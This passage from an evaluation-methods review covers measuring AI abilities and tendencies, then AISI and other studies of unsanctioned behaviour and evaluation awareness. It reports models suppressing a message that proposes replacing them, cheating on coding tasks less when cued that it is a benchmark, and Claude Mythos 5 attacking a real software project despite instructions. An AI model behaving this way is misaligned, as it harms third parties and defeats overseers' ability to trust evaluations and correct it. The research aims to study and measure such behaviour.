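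Faulty items lower AUROC. A system that solves 97% of ADeLe fails about 480 items. Suppose half of these failures are correct answers marked wrong, and the labels can't predict which. An assessor that ranks genuine failures correctly 85% of the time would then have an AUROC of about 0.68 (halfway between 0.85 and 0.5). An evaluator might attribute the low AUROC to the labels rather than to errors in the answer keys.

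The coding studies are a better guide to current systems in one respect, because those systems still fail many of the tasks. In Krsteski and Meyer's data, which include agents from 2026, the average success rate was 54%. Their results suggest forecasts for current agents are moderately useful on familiar benchmarks and weak on new ones. But Krsteski and Meyer didn't test demand labels like ADeLe's, and Ge and colleagues' 15 ratings cover only programming.

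Zhou and colleagues propose extending ADeLe with harder items and a second rubric. Annotators would use this rubric only on items now labelled 5+, to place them between 5 and 10. Each new system also has to take the test before anyone can train an assessor for it. Their reduced set, ADeLe-Light, has 6,179 items and gives nearly the same ability profiles as the full set. For the strongest systems, however, a smaller set of the same items would leave even fewer failures to learn from, so adding harder items with reliable answer keys is more urgent than shortening the test.

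## Can labelled scenarios measure how a system tends to behave?

A tendency, which researchers also call a propensity, is a systematic leaning towards one kind of behaviour, such as caution. A system can fail by being too cautious or not cautious enough. If it declines to answer at the slightest doubt, it will withhold correct answers, and if it answers every doubtful question, it will state falsehoods. Abilities are different, because having more of an ability, such as knowledge of chemistry, never makes success less likely.

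The logistic curves used for abilities can only rise or only fall. Suppose three systems differ only in caution. The timid and reckless systems each pass 40% of a test, and the moderate one passes 95%. If they are evenly spaced on a scale of caution, the best-fitting logistic curve is a flat line at 58%, and an analyst would conclude that caution makes no difference.

### A curve with two sides

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives each item a band of suitable tendencies instead of a single demand level. For example, one item offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15, compared with $10 and $5). A system that is a little too cautious will take the $10, while only a very reckless one will choose the 1% chance of $500. On a scale where positive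 numbers mean caution and negative numbers mean risk-seeking, the band for this item runs from −3 to +1.

The chance of success is the product of two logistic curves:

P(success) = A × σ(k(t − lower)) × σ(k(upper − t))

Here t is the system's tendency, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). One curve rises at the lower edge of the band and the other falls at the upper edge, so together they form a hill. With r for half the band's width and a for the basic steepness, the other two terms are:

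k = a + exp(1/r) − 1

A = 1/σ(kr)²

The first makes the edges steeper when the band is narrow. The second raises the curve's peak to 100%. Success at either edge stays close to 50%, as it does at the demand level in an ordinary ability curve. If the upper edge moves to infinity, the falling curve disappears and the formula becomes the two-parameter logistic model, so abilities are a special case.

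For the betting question with a = 1, the chance of success is 100% at −1, 90% at 0, 54% at +1 and 17% at +2. The formula puts the peak in the middle of the band, which here means a mild taste for risk. This is odd, because a system at 0 has no bias and should always pick the best bet.

### How the questions got their bands

GPT-4.1 did the annotation, using rubrics with levels from −3 to +3. Starting at 0, it went through the levels one at a time, once downwards and once upwards. At each level, it assessed whether a system at that level would still choose the unbiased option more than half the time, and in each direction it stopped at the first level where it judged that the system would not.

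A band needs two numbers because its midpoint alone is ambiguous. The band is centred on 0 both for a question where the tendency is irrelevant and for one that requires strict neutrality, but it is very wide in the first case and very narrow in the second.

The formula can mislead when a question's band reaches the end of the scale. One of the published questions offers a certain $500, a certain $400 or a 75.2% chance of $515, and its band runs from −1 to +3. More caution would never make a system refuse the $500, so the band stops at +3 only because the rubric has no higher level. Unless the analyst treats the band as having no upper limit, the formula gives an extremely cautious system a 54% chance of getting this question right.

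### Twelve models and four tendencies

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. For each, they wrote about 350 multiple-choice questions, which they kept easy so that failures would come from bias rather than lack of ability. They tested 12 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and o1, under eight conditions. In seven, the system prompt asked for a level of bias from −3 to +3, and in the eighth there was no such prompt. For each condition, they used a program to search for the tendency that made the model's right and wrong answers most probable.

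The estimates mostly followed the prompts. The correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency. Extraversion was the exception, with only four of the 12 models reaching 0.9.

This shows that the measure responds to a change in behaviour. It tells us less about how models behave when nobody tells them what to prefer. For strong caution, for instance, the model was instructed to take the safe option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value. A model that obeys this prompt will get a high score for caution, which shows that it follows instructions but not necessarily that it tends to be cautious.

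The estimates without a prompt are less reliable. GPT-4o and o1 both got −1.34 for risk, a clear preference for gambling, with a standard error of only 0.02. But the fitted curve explained none of the variation in either model's answers. That both models got the same value suggests it reflects the questions more than the models. In another condition, o1's estimate was −13.7 with a standard error of 393, because its answers could not be used to determine how far beyond the scale it lay.

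### What tendency labels add to a forecast

The researchers then tested whether tendency labels improve an assessor that already has ADeLe's 18 demand levels. They used 360 questions with accompanying passages. Half of the passages did not contain the answer, and in those cases the correct response was to decline. Results are available for nine models, each prompted to be reserved, neutral or overconfident.

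Across these 27 combinations, the average AUROC was 0.667 with the ability labels alone and 0.683 with the label for ultracrepidarianism added. The added label raised the AUROC in 18 of the combinations. Adding the other three tendencies left the average at 0.683, which is reassuring because a preference for red should not matter here. Replacing the band with its midpoint removed most of the gain.

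A second test used 12 models and six of ADeLe's source benchmarks, none of which was designed to measure a tendency. On familiar benchmarks, the tendency labels added nothing detectable (0.0015). On held-out benchmarks, they added 0.019, with gains for ten of the 12 models. The reported p-value of 0.007 overstates the evidence because it was calculated as if the models were independent, when all were tested on the same six benchmarks.

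Romero-Alvarado and colleagues conclude that tendencies estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on others. Their forecasts don't quite test this, because the assessors didn't use the tendency scores from the purpose-built tests. They used the questions' labels and learned from each model's results on other questions. The study supports the narrower claim that labelling how much bias a question tolerates helps a little in predicting which models will fail it.

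### Are tendencies stable enough to measure?

A system may be cautious about money and careless with files. If so, no single score can describe how cautious it is, and its score on one set of scenarios is a poor guide to its score on another.

The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, studied unsanctioned behaviour, such as an AI assistant suppressing a message that recommends replacing the assistant. They built 11 scenarios and varied 12 attributes independently and at random, including whether the AI had a goal that conflicted with its users' and how much irrelevant text the scenario contained. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models and fitted a logistic regression.

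They report how much each attribute changes the odds of misbehaviour, and put little weight on the rate itself. Their first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they revised the scenarios until some appeared. The resulting rate therefore depends as much on the revisions as on the models. To keep the revisions from favouring one attribute, they tested them on random combinations of attributes and on randomly chosen models.

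Giving the AI a goal or a conflict of goals increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. Threats to the AI had less consistent effects, and the effects of human oversight were even less consistent. Irrelevant text made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and made almost no difference to Google's.

So the objection is partly right, but an evaluator can measure the instability by using many scenarios and reporting the spread between them along with the average. It makes sense to summarise a tendency as a single number if it holds across 11 scenarios, but not if it reverses between them.

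Even a stable effect needs interpretation. The recent Claude models reacted especially strongly to goal conflict in a scenario where a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models had often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. This counted as unsanctioned behaviour, but it could be ordinary prudence.

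### How much a scenario looks like a test

How artificial a scenario looks can undermine measurements of all the other attributes. If a system behaves differently when a scenario looks artificial, a rate measured on artificial scenarios may not hold in actual use.

Suppose a system misbehaves in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of an evaluator's runs, the measured rate is 2.7%. If it suspects one in only 10% of real use, the real rate is 18.2%. The error can also go the other way. If the system misbehaves in 20% of the runs it thinks are simulated, because it believes nobody will be hurt, and in 2% of the rest, the same evaluation gives a rate of 19.3% when the real rate is 3.8%.

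According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. The model may have considered this without believing it, and the figure doesn't show how its behaviour changed. But at that rate, 1,000 runs would include only about 40 in which the model didn't consider the possibility. That leaves very few runs for comparison, and they might come from unusual scenarios.

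An experiment avoids this problem by changing only the cue and leaving the rest of the scenario alone. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a programming environment that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from one environment, peralice calls the work tentative, and an explicit announcement is a much stronger cue than an implausible email address. Still, a drop of 27 points is hard to dismiss, and the difference between the two versions suggests that an adjustment for realism worked out on one version may be useless for the next.

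An incident at AISI in July 2026 illustrates the opposite error. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by real people who had nothing to do with the test, and its reasoning referred to them as "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person.

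When asked directly after about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would do harm and was outside the task. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A questionnaire about the same scenario would have given a very different picture of the model than its actions did.

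The replays were themselves simulations, so a model that treated the maintainer as fictional was in a sense correct. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Claude models partly because it more often noticed that the test might be about alignment. Test items therefore need separate labels for "looks simulated" and "looks like an alignment test", because the first may encourage misbehaviour and the second may suppress it.

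### Realistic to whom?

The easiest way to label realism is to ask people. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), five raters judged each of 100 scenarios on qualities such as plausibility and naturalness, and the average rating was 4.10 out of 5. But people may miss cues that a language model detects, such as a suspiciously tidy inbox, and a second language model used as a rater may detect different cues from the one under test, so a high rating shows only that the raters found a scenario believable.

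Evaluators could instead take the label from the tested system. They can count how often its written reasoning mentions a test, as AISI did, but Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, warns that more capable models will probably be better at concealing their awareness of being tested. Evaluators can also examine the model's internal activity. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B that could separate test prompts from real ones. This shows that the model represents the difference, but not that the difference affects its behaviour.

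Anthropic's measure tries to capture both awareness of a test and its influence on the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge reads an account of the model's internal states and scores how far awareness of a test shaped a choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, the level at which the awareness is connected to a concrete choice. This is compatible with AISI's 96%, because the scenarios differ and a model can think of a possibility without acting on it. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, which an evaluator would need to know to correct a measured rate.

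The label matters less if the evaluator varies how realistic the scenarios are and tracks how the behaviour changes. If misbehaviour stays at 3% as scenarios come closer to real work, the rate in real use is probably close to 3%. If it climbs from 3% to 6% to 12%, the real rate could be higher still. But going from the most realistic test to real use is always an extrapolation. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a system that has merely picked up quirks of test prompts can produce the same test results as one that deliberately behaves well under observation. Checking the extrapolation requires records of what the system did in real use, labelled for the same behaviour.
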